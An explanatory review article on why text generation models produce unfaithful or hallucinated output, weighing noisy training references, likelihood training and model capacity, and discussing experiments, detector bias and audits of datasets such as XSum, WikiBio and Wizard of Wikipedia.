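# Why text generation models produce unfaithful output: noisy training data, training method and model capacity

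## Unfaithful text and its three suspected causes

A text generation model is a program that writes sentences in response to an input. In many uses, the input includes a source, such as an article to summarize, a sentence to translate, a table to describe, or a passage that holds the answer to a question. The output should then contain only what the source supports. Models often produce output that the source does not support but that reads just as smoothly. Researchers call such output unfaithful or, more loosely, hallucinated. The harm depends on the task. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of summaries of patient records and machine-translated instructions for a medicine, where an invented detail could endanger a life.

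Another survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), named the dataset, the training method and the expressiveness of the model as three factors behind unfaithful text.

### Faithful and factual

Li and colleagues illustrate the errors with a short news passage. According to the passage, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and scientists doubt that a COVID-19 vaccine will be ready within the year, although clinical trials have begun.

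The summary "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" is faithful to this passage. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014" is an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents material from the source, which gives 2014 as the year of the outbreak. "China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine" is an extrinsic hallucination because no reader could infer it from the passage. It is also factual, meaning true of the world whether or not the source mentions it.

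The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction in this form comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which does not count paraphrases, or anything the document implies, as hallucination. Maynez and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, consider an output unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported span of words. Readers can therefore infer little from a percentage of unfaithful summaries about how much of each summary is wrong.

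The border between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is less clear than the examples suggest. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination as contradicting the source, and their example is a summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021. That year contradicts the source but appears nowhere in it, so a reader who classifies errors by where the material came from might well call it extrinsic.

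A model's output can also be factually correct but unfaithful to the context it was given. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) includes an example in which the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. The answer would have been faithful but wrong if the model had repeated 2001.

Evaluators still confuse faithfulness with factual correctness. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments of factual correctness on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and compared them with automatic graders' labels. A grader that applies a faithfulness rule marks down every claim missing from the dataset's short answer key, including true elaborations. Telling graders to judge factual correctness brought their labels closer to the human ones for most pairings of grading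 model and answering model.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that every evaluation should state which "world" it checks claims against. In their opening example, a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false in the chosen world. Judged against the Ebola passage alone, the sentence about China would be "unknown" (unless the passage is assumed to be complete), whereas Li and colleagues would call it unfaithful. Some recent work also uses "extrinsic" differently. *The Map of Misbelief* uses it for content that is not grounded in the training data, while the summarization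 studies behind the three-cause scheme use the older sense, which is relative to the source.

### What likelihood training asks for

Models of this kind write one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a fragment of a word). Given the source x and the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these:

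p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

In conditional generation, a model produces text from a source. To train the model, developers collect many sources and pair each with a reference, the text they want the model to reproduce. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the references as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing cross-entropy, also called log loss, which for each word of the reference is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the reference continues with "2019" and the model gave "2019" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that word is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

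No term in this sum measures whether the source supports the reference. An unsupported word in a reference counts as much as a supported one, so, as Maynez and colleagues remark, likelihood training does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

One of their examples is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The human-written reference mentions the "2016" election, though the article never gives the year. Now imagine 100 articles like it, so similar that nothing in them indicates which references will include a year. Thirty references add one and seventy do not. Let q be the probability that the model adds a year. Leaving aside which year it picks, the total loss on this choice is

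L(q) = −30 ln q − 70 ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 30/q = 70/(1 − q), so q = 0.3, where the loss is about 61. The loss rises to about 76 for a more cautious model with q = 0.1 and about 139 for one with q = 0.01. It is infinite for a model that never adds an unsupported year, because that model gives thirty of the references zero probability. A model therefore minimizes its training loss by adding an unsupported year 30% of the time, which reproduces the fault at the rate it occurs in the references.

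Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain calibration by analogy with a weather forecaster, whose 30% forecasts should be followed by rain about 30% of the time. Minimizing cross-entropy pushes a model toward calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage, since a low loss requires the model to cover as much of the reference distribution as it can, including the unwanted parts.

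The invented proportions are close to real ones. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, sorted 300 headlines from Gigaword, a news summarization dataset, and found that 35% required facts absent from the model's input text. In one headline, a Microsoft upgrade becomes available on "Thursday", a day that does not appear in the input. They argue that a model that gives "Thursday" a high probability there must also invent dates for other articles.

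Direct evidence of the imitation comes from machine translation. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard datasets, the supposed translation was largely a copy of the source sentence. Their English–French model gave the first word of such a copy a probability that matched the actual rate of copying, but copies made up a larger share of its finished translations, 2.6% to 3.5%, depending on how many candidate sentences the search considered at once.

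So decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, can change the rate by itself. In the counting example, a decoder that samples at random from the model's probabilities adds a year 30% of the time. A decoder that always picks the likelier option would never add one, but it would add one every time if 60 of the 100 references had included a year.

### The three causes

Li and colleagues discuss references that diverge from their sources as a problem with the dataset. Developers often take shortcuts when assembling training pairs. For example, XSum, a collection of BBC articles, uses each article's introductory sentence as its summary, but journalists put information in that sentence that the rest of the article omits. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the references they checked. If noisy references were the only cause, text sampled from a well-trained model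 would contain the same kinds of unsupported material about as often as the references do. Clean references would then solve the problem, and a better model would not help because it would imitate the noise more exactly.

The training method is a suspected cause for two reasons. First, the likelihood objective scores words and does not reward faithfulness. Second, training creates exposure bias, because the model learns to predict each word from the correct preceding words but in use must continue from its own output, including its mistakes. If the training method were the only cause, unfaithful output would appear even with error-free references, and changing the method without changing the data or the model would fix it. If exposure bias were responsible, errors should also become more frequent as the output gets longer, particularly after a first mistake.

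According to the survey, a model that lacks expressiveness represents its input poorly and so cannot draw inferences across a document. If this is the cause, the errors would persist even with clean data and a different training objective, and only a different kind of model would fix them. They should be mostly intrinsic and occur mainly on sources whose facts need combining. Li and colleagues cite the finding that models' summaries misrepresent the article far more often than the reference summaries do. Imitation of the references does not easily explain this difference, but a perfectly expressive model that was badly trained would also produce it, so the finding does not show that limited expressiveness is the cause.

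Dataset and method are also hard to separate in principle. The unsupported year in the counting example appears only when the data contains the thirty noisy references and the training objective requires the model to cover them. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the error, though it is still reasonable to ask which is easier to remove.

No single cause accounts for the published error rates. Li and colleagues compile human judgments of summaries from several models on XSum and on CNN/DM, a news dataset with fewer unsupported references. PEGASUS, a model pretrained on large amounts of text before it learned to summarize, produced unfaithful summaries 60.7% of the time on XSum and 13.3% on CNN/DM. For a Transformer (the standard neural network design for language) without pretraining, the figures were 96.9% and 74.8%. The rate therefore varied greatly with both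 the dataset and the model. The survey attributes the gap between datasets mainly to the references. That is plausible, but XSum summaries are also harder to produce, because each is a single sentence that a model cannot simply copy from the article.

### Expressiveness, fit and knowledge

"The model" is the vaguest of the three suspected causes. Expressiveness, in the strict sense, is the range of output distributions that a family of models could produce under some setting of its parameters. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. The correct endings of "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must give "her" the same probability in both sentences. If that probability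 is a, the model errs at least 1 − a of the time on the first sentence and at least a of the time on the second, which averages to at least one half. More data, cleaner data or a better objective would not lower this bound.

A model family can also be expressive enough to contain a good model that training does not find. Kalai and colleagues list this separately from the case where the family contains no good model, although the two can look identical from the outside.

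Missing knowledge is a separate cause. A model cannot predict a stranger's birthday if its training data never mention it, regardless of the model's capacity or how well it was trained. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining on finite data pushes models toward such errors even when every training sentence is true, so noisy data cannot fully explain false output.

When a task has a source text, though, a model's knowledge mainly affects whether the details it adds are true. A summarizer that has learned the date of the London election elsewhere will add the right year to its summary of the Goldsmith article, and one that hasn't will guess. Both summaries are unfaithful because the year isn't in the article. One pretrained system in the study by Maynez and colleagues correctly added "2016" but renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin" in the same sentence.

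Li and colleagues do not separate these. Under poor representation, they also discuss pretrained models that rely on memorized facts over the input, and decoders that favor common words for fluency. Other surveys group the causes differently. Ji and colleagues put data in one group and everything related to training and inference in another, which includes representation, decoding and memorized knowledge. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) traces the causes through the whole development of a model, from data collection and architecture to inference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds two factors that don't clearly fit any of the three: prompts unlike anything in training, and questions that are computationally too hard for any system to answer.

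### Why the diagnosis matters

Each cause needs a different fix, and the fixes have different drawbacks. For noisy data, Ji and colleagues describe annotators who rewrite references to remove unsupported phrases, and automatic filters that score each pair and discard the worst. Rewriting is slow, and filtering out whole pairs discards good material, since a reference with one unsupported phrase may be sound everywhere else.

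Some methods change the training objective without changing the dataset. Kang and Hashimoto's method first trains on all the examples and then ignores those with the highest loss, on the grounds that they are more likely to contain unsupported facts. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to reward output that passes a separate check for consistency with the source. Changes to the model itself range from new components for reading the source to larger pretrained networks.

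A wrong diagnosis can waste all of this work. If a team perfects its references but then trains a trigram model, the model will still choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" half the time. A much larger model trained by likelihood on the hundred London articles will add a year 30% of the time, though the year may be right more often.

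## How experiments tell the causes apart

Let U(D, T, M) be the rate of unfaithful output from a model M trained on data D by method T. The effect of a cause is the change in U when an experimenter alters only that cause. If D′ is a cleaned version of D, the effect of the noise is U(D, T, M) − U(D′, T, M). Comparing XSum with CNN/DM does not measure the effect of noise, because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

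### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers often clean the data, then train the same model on it with the same loss. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, did this with XLSum, a collection of BBC articles in 45 languages. They built a classifier to predict whether an article entails its summary, discarded the pairs that failed, and fine-tuned the same pretrained network on the full and the filtered data. Filtering also changes how many articles the model trains on, and which ones. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) avoids this by rewriting poor references, which keeps every example. Some researchers in machine translation have instead added noise to clean data, so that they know exactly how much they added.

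Other experiments keep the data and the model the same and change the loss. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained summarizers normally for a while, then excluded the words with the highest loss from the training objective. They report that this made models trained on XSum substantially more factual without making them copy more. But ignoring a word during training is much like deleting it from the reference, so the result does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

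Changing one property of the model at a time is harder. Aharoni and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-XXL, which scored 64.4 out of 100 on their entailment classifier, while the much smaller mT5-Base scored 53.4. But a different team had trained the smaller model, so the two may differ in more than size. A larger pretrained model also usually retains more facts, so expressiveness and knowledge change together. Experimenters can keep the size fixed and change only the initialization, the parameter values from which fine-tuning starts. Goyal and colleagues started one model from ordinary BART, a pretrained network, and another from a BART already fine-tuned on XSum, whose summaries copy little. After a small number of steps on CNN/DM, both copied heavily.

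Researchers can also use a single training run as an experiment by saving the model at intervals, so that only the amount of training varies while data, loss and architecture stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues examined ten such checkpoints. On XSum, BART's copying fell to the level of the references within the first 10% of training and stayed there, while an automatic detector found factual errors in gradually more sentences. Because errors increased while copying was constant, Goyal and colleagues attribute the increase to unsupported details in the references. On CNN/DM, errors rose whenever copying fell, so the checkpoints could not show whether the errors had a cause other than reduced copying. *FactPEGASUS* (2022), which describes a summarizer pretrained and fine-tuned for factuality, reports that sentence errors rose by only 4.8 points during fine-tuning. Later researchers have measured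 language models in the same way after each stage of training, including DPO.

Finally, researchers can invent facts that no model has seen. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) teaches a model some invented facts through further pretraining and withholds others. The researchers then fine-tune the model on questions that mix known and unknown facts in chosen proportions, and test it on a third set of facts that it learned in pretraining but did not see in fine-tuning. If the model does worse on this set after fine-tuning with unknown facts than without them, the unknown facts are responsible. The researchers know every correct answer, though invented facts may be simpler than real ones.

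### Why the causes have no fixed shares

Even perfect experiments would not divide the errors neatly among the causes. The unfaithfulness rates in this table are invented. "Robust loss" stands for any training objective that gives less weight to suspect references.

| | Likelihood training | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy data | 40% | 25% |
| Clean data | 20% | 18% |

Cleaning the data reduces errors by 20 points under likelihood training but only 7 under the robust loss. Switching to the robust loss reduces errors by 15 points on noisy data but only 2 on clean data. Making both changes reduces errors by 22 points, rather than the 35 expected from adding their separate effects, because they mostly remove the same errors.

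There is therefore no unique way to divide the 22 points between the two causes. Averaging over the two possible orders of the changes would credit cleaning with 13.5 points and the loss with 8.5. That average is a convention, and it would mislead a team that already uses the robust loss and can gain only 7 points from cleaning. The remaining 18% could come from the model, the decoder, noise that the cleaning missed, or a fault that both losses share.

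Aharoni and colleagues' human ratings provide a real table of this kind, with length of training as the second factor. For each dataset, they chose one checkpoint by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, and a much earlier one by the entailment classifier. With unfiltered data, raters found 44% of summaries fully supported at the later checkpoint and 47% at the earlier one. With filtered data, the figures were 46% and 52%. Filtering therefore added 2 points at the later checkpoint and 5 at the earlier one, so filtering and choosing the earlier checkpoint reinforced each other. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

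### Dataset size

To find out how much of the benefit of filtering came from having less data, Aharoni and colleagues trained a control model on a random subset with as many examples in each language as the filtered data. The model trained on all the data scored 64.4 on the entailment classifier, the control 69.6 and the filtered model 72.2. The control gained 5.2 points even though its data should be about as noisy as the full dataset, which leaves 2.6 of the filtered model's 7.8-point gain for removing unsupported references rather than random examples. It is unclear why less data should help. Perhaps it amounts to a shorter training run, since models in the checkpoint experiments learned unsupported details late in training.

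Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, used a similar control on XSum. They scored every reference with three automatic measures and dropped the worst quarter on each, which left 58% of the data. On two of the measures, a model trained on a random 58% did nearly as well as one trained on the cleaned 58%, and both beat the model trained on everything. The third measure, DAE, checks each grammatical relation in a summary against the article. On DAE, the model trained on the random subset scored 0.413, compared with 0.420 for the full data and 0.447 for the cleaned data. This result deserves the most weight because DAE was the best of the three at detecting content that the article lacks. Guo and colleagues take the random subset's gains as further evidence that too much erroneous data does harm. But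 the random subset has the same proportion of errors as the full data, so a cleaner mix cannot explain its gains.

Differences in the amount of training data can also hide an effect. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on financial text. After 1,000 examples of financial writing, an automatic check found invented sums of money in 82.5% of its summaries. Training on 2,500 further examples of financial questions and arithmetic raised this by about 8 points, to 90.8%. But a control trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone scored 64.6%, so at equal volume the extra material appears to have added 26 points. The control often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it fewer chances to invent figures. Li and Liu say that this does not affect the 26-point difference, but the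 difference is calculated from the control's 64.6%, which the repetition may have lowered.

### Copying

A summary that copies its source phrase by phrase rarely misstates it. If a filter favors reference summaries that copy, a model trained on the filtered data may become more faithful just by copying more, without understanding the source any better.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much copying alone can improve faithfulness. They sorted the training pairs in Gigaword by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source. They then fine-tuned BART separately on each quarter of the sorted data, with no special measures to improve faithfulness, and asked raters to judge each model's summaries of 200 articles.

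| Training data | Coverage of output | Rated faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| All the data, loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |

The four quarters form a curve of faithfulness against copying. Ladhak and colleagues argue that a method makes real progress only if it lands above this curve. Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of ignoring high-loss examples, does not land above it. A straight line between the two nearest points on the curve gives 87.8% faithfulness at the same level of coverage, slightly more than the method achieved.

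The Gigaword figures from Ladhak and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the gains from such methods come mainly from copying. Going by the curve, the extra coverage from loss truncation would add only about 0.6 points of faithfulness, but the method gained 3.8. Ordinary training on all the data started almost 4 points below the curve, and loss truncation closed most of that gap. It is also unclear why training on the full dataset gives less faithful output than training on a quarter of it at similar coverage, and this resembles the random-subset results.

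Some methods score above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues generated a summary with each of the four models trained on a quarter of the data, then chose the one that copied least among those a classifier judged faithful. Raters found 84.2% of the chosen summaries faithful at 64.6% coverage, compared with about 82% on the curve at the same coverage. *FactPEGASUS* also reports a result above the curve on Gigaword.

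Aharoni and colleagues tested for copying more directly by training a model on the examples whose summaries overlapped most with their articles. It scored 67.4, lower than even the model trained on the random subset (69.6), so selecting for copying does not explain their filter's advantage.

The training method can also cause copying. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a summarizer trained on the judgments of labelers who had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying. The summarizer learned to copy almost everything, which made its summaries accurate.

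### Errors in the measurement

Many of these rates come from automatic detectors. Suppose a detector flags a share s of the unfaithful outputs and, mistakenly, a share f of the faithful ones. If the true rate of unfaithful output is u, the detector will report

s·u + f·(1 − u) = f + (s − f)·u.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so s = 0.7 and f = 0.1. With those error rates, the 40% and 20% in the invented table would appear as 34% and 22%, and the measured effect of cleaning would be 12 points instead of 20.

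Researchers can correct for this if they estimate s and f from a sample with human labels, but the correction can mislead if they assume the judge has the same error rates for both models in a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on two language models' answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, s − f was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates could make the less accurate model appear confidently ahead.

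Cleaning the training data could easily change the detector's error rates, because the model may then copy more, and copied sentences are easier to verify than paraphrases. Suppose two models are each unfaithful 20% of the time, and a detector catches 70% of the unfaithful outputs from both. If it wrongly flags 25% of the faithful outputs from a model that paraphrases but only 5% from one that copies, the measured rates of unfaithfulness will be 34% and 18%, a 16-point improvement when the true rates are the same.

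Li and Liu's experiment contains errors of this sort. On one set of inputs, their check for vague quantitative claims flagged 41% of the original model's summaries, mainly because the model had correctly repeated phrases such as "remained stable". Their check for sums of money flagged 35% of its summaries of real company filings that contained figures, and they attribute these cases to amounts the model had copied correctly. The most reliable evidence therefore comes from the 120 inputs that contain no amounts, where any sum of money must be invented. On these inputs, the check flagged 0.8% of the original model's summaries, 96.7% after training on financial writing, and 90.0% after the questions and arithmetic were added to the training mix. Fine-tuning clearly caused the model to invent amounts, but the extra material did not make the problem worse on these inputs.

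Using one classifier both to filter the data and to grade the output creates another bias, because the model may learn whatever the classifier happens to favor. At the checkpoints chosen by ROUGE, Aharoni and colleagues' filter raised the classifier's score by 7.8 points, but the share of summaries that human raters judged to be supported rose by only 2 points. Their size-matched comparison relies on the classifier alone.

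*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 750 summaries from ten language models, concentrating on passages where popular detectors disagreed. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) of 62%, where guessing would give 50%. That corresponds to an s − f, the share of unfaithful summaries flagged minus the share of faithful ones flagged, of about 0.25, so a true difference of 20 points would look like 5. Detectors should do better on ordinary summaries, since these were chosen to be hard. Human labels are not a perfect standard either.

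The annotators also disagreed. Most were specialists in hallucination detection, but in the first round their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Bao and colleagues added the labels "questionable", for disputed cases, and "benign", for unsupported content that a reader would accept. The models' ranking depends on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third best of the ten models with a rate of 48% when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but came seventh with 83% when all three labels did.

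Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to define the border between faithful and unfaithful output more exactly. They call a sentence "out-dependent" if the source alone does not imply it but the source combined with outside knowledge does. For example, one passage mentions the golfer Jack Nicklaus wearing a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament, which a reader can confirm only by knowing what the jacket means. In VeriGray, their benchmark of 2,044 summary sentences, 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous in their wording. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were clearly unfaithful and another 16% fell into these two uncertain groups, so its rate of unfaithful sentences could be anywhere from 6% to 22%, depending on whether those groups count as unfaithful. With the uncertain sentences removed, the best detector reached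 a balanced accuracy of 84%.

### Splitting a model's uncertainty

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, looked for the source of errors in the probabilities of models that were already trained. They measured uncertainty about the next word by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one word has all the probability and highest when every word is equally likely. For each design they trained five models and split the uncertainty in two:

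- The aleatoric part, attributed to the data, is the average of the five models' entropies.
- The epistemic part, attributed to the model, is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the aleatoric part.

In their illustration, three models each assign probabilities to three possible words. If every model gives each word a probability of one third, the total entropy is ln 3, about 1.10, and all of it is aleatoric. If each model instead gives 98% to a different word, the averaged prediction is still one third for each word and the total is still 1.10. But each model alone has an entropy of only 0.11, so the other 0.99 is epistemic, meaning it comes from disagreement among the models.

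Xiao and Wang applied the split to four designs of image captioning model, where a hallucination is an object that the source picture does not show. In all four, epistemic uncertainty correlated with hallucination more strongly than aleatoric uncertainty did. Both correlations were weak, with coefficients from 0.27 to 0.36 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.13 to 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty.

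They then changed the decoder to penalize uncertain captions. With the strongest penalty on epistemic uncertainty, the share of hallucinated objects in one model's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, and 4.6% of captions became generic. The strongest aleatoric penalty reduced hallucinated objects only to 4.1% and made 28.4% of captions generic, often a remark that there was no image to describe. For descriptions of tables, a moderate epistemic penalty raised the share of faithful outputs from 79% to 84%, but with a stronger penalty the share was only 80%. Each of these table figures comes from 100 outputs, too few to establish a five-point gain.

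Splitting a model's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts can help predict which words are likely to be wrong and guide a decoder away from them. It cannot show whether the dataset, the training method or the model's expressiveness caused an error, because Xiao and Wang varied none of these. The two parts also don't match the causes their names suggest. Xiao and Wang note that mismatched training pairs raise epistemic uncertainty, so a fault in the data can show up in the part attributed to the model.

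The split can also wrongly attribute uncertainty to the data. Five trigram models trained on equal numbers of "her mind" and "his mind" sentences would all give "her" and "his" a probability of one half. Because the models agree, the split would attribute all their uncertainty to the data, although the cause is the limit on what a trigram model can represent. And if all 100 references in the London example had added the unsupported year, five well-trained models would add it with confidence, and neither kind of uncertainty would reveal the error.

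## Unsupported content in references and in model output

Training a generation model can take hundreds of thousands of references. Few developers can afford to have people write that many, so they often pair existing texts instead. XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles. WikiBio, a dataset for describing tables, pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography (the panel of facts beside the article) with the article's opening sentence. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, points out that such pairing rules inevitably let in phrases that the input does not support.

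The people who wrote these references were not working from the sources. The opening sentences used as summaries in XSum contain facts that the journalists left out of the rest of the article, and Wikipedia editors write from whatever they have read about a person. The infobox for Michael Dahlquist gives his dates, birthplace and occupation, drummer, but mentions no band. WikiBio pairs it with a sentence that calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* and remark that no system could be expected to produce the extra information from the table alone.

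Dialogue datasets have another source of noise, because the crowdworkers who wrote the conversations were given source passages but had little incentive to keep to them. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one worker plays an expert who receives a snippet of Wikipedia at each turn. The other worker asks whether the expert surfs. The snippet only defines surfing, but the expert replies that they absolutely love to surf. That answer is fine between two people, but a model that learns from it will claim a hobby it cannot have.

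### Audits of XSum and WikiBio

The reference rate of a dataset is the share of its references that contain unsupported content. XSum's rate of 76.9% comes from 500 articles that Maynez and colleagues drew at random from the test set. Three annotators, trained over two pilot rounds, read each article and marked the unsupported words in its summary as intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three had marked the same word, so a majority rule would have given the same rate or a higher one. Extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that is not in the article, appeared in 73.1% of the references, and intrinsic ones, which misrepresent the article, appeared in 7.4%. Even an intrinsic hallucination can be harmless. For example, a journalist's use of "President Obama" counts as one if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without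 connecting the two.

Dhingra and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge whether each reference in 1,100 WikiBio examples contained only what a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote, 38% did, and the other 62% contained unsupported content.

This figure is less reliable than the one for XSum. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.71 for the XSum references but only 0.30 for WikiBio. Dhingra and colleagues found that their workers disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer from a table. Filippova's examples show how easily a strict annotator could reject a reference that a generous one would accept. A birthplace of Paris suggests that someone is French but doesn't prove it, and a midfielder who has played for Juventus is surely a soccer player even if the infobox has no occupation field.

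### Three dialogue datasets and three models

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited both references and model output to find out whether the data or the models were responsible for unsupported content. Two annotators with a background in linguistics labeled 200 random training responses from each of three datasets: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (conversations about films) and TopicalChat (conversations on many topics).

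The annotators labelled a response faithful if the source passage supported everything in it, and fully or partly hallucinated otherwise. They counted opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinations. They also had the labels "generic", for remarks without content such as "Sounds good", and "uncooperative", for responses that the passage supported but that didn't fit the conversation.

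More than 60% of the references were hallucinated in every dataset. The most common kind in each was what the linguistic scheme calls disclosure, where the speaker reveals thoughts, feelings or experiences. It made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Much of the noise is therefore small talk, so these rates are a poorer measure of false statements than the word "hallucinated" might suggest. The workers also brought in outside facts, some true and some false.

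To check the result on a larger sample, Dziri and colleagues then had four crowdworkers label another 4,000 training responses from Wizard of Wikipedia. The share of noisy responses was 74.4%, up from 62.0% in the first sample. They treat this as confirmation. It does confirm that most of the references are noisy, but the difference between the two samples is too large to be chance. Perhaps the crowdworkers applied the labels more strictly.

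To measure the models, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned three on each dataset, although for one combination they used a published model instead:

- GPT-2, a general-purpose language model, received the passage and the conversation as one long text.
- DoHA, built on BART, has separate attention mechanisms for the passage and the conversation.
- CTRL is GPT-2 with control tokens, a method from *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021). During training, each response comes with tags for features such as objective voice and overlap with the passage. In use, the developer sets the tags to the values that go with faithful responses.

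The same two annotators labeled 200 test responses from each model. The table gives the percentage hallucinated in full or in part.

| Dataset | References | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

Amplification is Dziri and colleagues' term for how much a model's hallucination rate exceeds that of the references. For GPT-2 it was 19.2 percentage points on Wizard of Wikipedia and about 15 on the other two datasets. The overall rate understates how far GPT-2 departed from its training data. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of its responses were entirely hallucinated, compared with 19.7% of the references, while 15.2% mixed supported and unsupported content, compared with 42.3% of the references. The human workers tended to combine a fact from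 the snippet with a personal remark, and the model mostly left out the fact. When a user asked for its thoughts on cinematography, for instance, it produced a reply about being in school for the subject and having over 15 years of experience in photography.

CTRL looks much better on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42.0% of its responses there were uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the references. Most of the uncooperative responses copied much or all of the snippet, regardless of the conversation. In reply to the cinematography question, CTRL agreed with the user, who had made no statement to agree with, and then recited the definition. On this dataset, 19.5% of CTRL's responses were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the human references. CTRL also fell short of the references on CMU-DoG (13.5% against 16.2%) and TopicalChat (12.1% against 22.9%). Its training steers it away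 from first-person pronouns, so when it hallucinated, it added unsupported facts, whereas GPT-2 and DoHA added personal remarks.

### Does amplification point to a fault in the model?

Dziri and colleagues conclude that hallucination results from weaknesses in the models as well as problems in the training data. There is good evidence that GPT-2's responses contained unsupported content more often than the reference responses did. With 200 responses in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of about nine percentage points, and GPT-2's gap was larger than that on all three datasets. DoHA's gap was larger only on TopicalChat, and CTRL's on none.

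The inference from this excess to a faulty model is weaker, partly because the decoder can change the rate by itself, as in the London example. Dziri and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws each word from the smallest set of most likely words whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 60%. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 62% of the responses in some situation begin with "I" and lead to a personal remark. That option alone exceeds 60%, so the decoder would produce a personal remark every time. Real probabilities are spread over many more words, and the decoder could also lower the rate, but a rate of 81% in the output, against 62% in the references, does not by itself show that the model learned anything wrong. Dziri and colleagues also suspected sampling, along with exposure bias, likelihood training on noisy references and biases from pretraining, but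 did not test any of the four.

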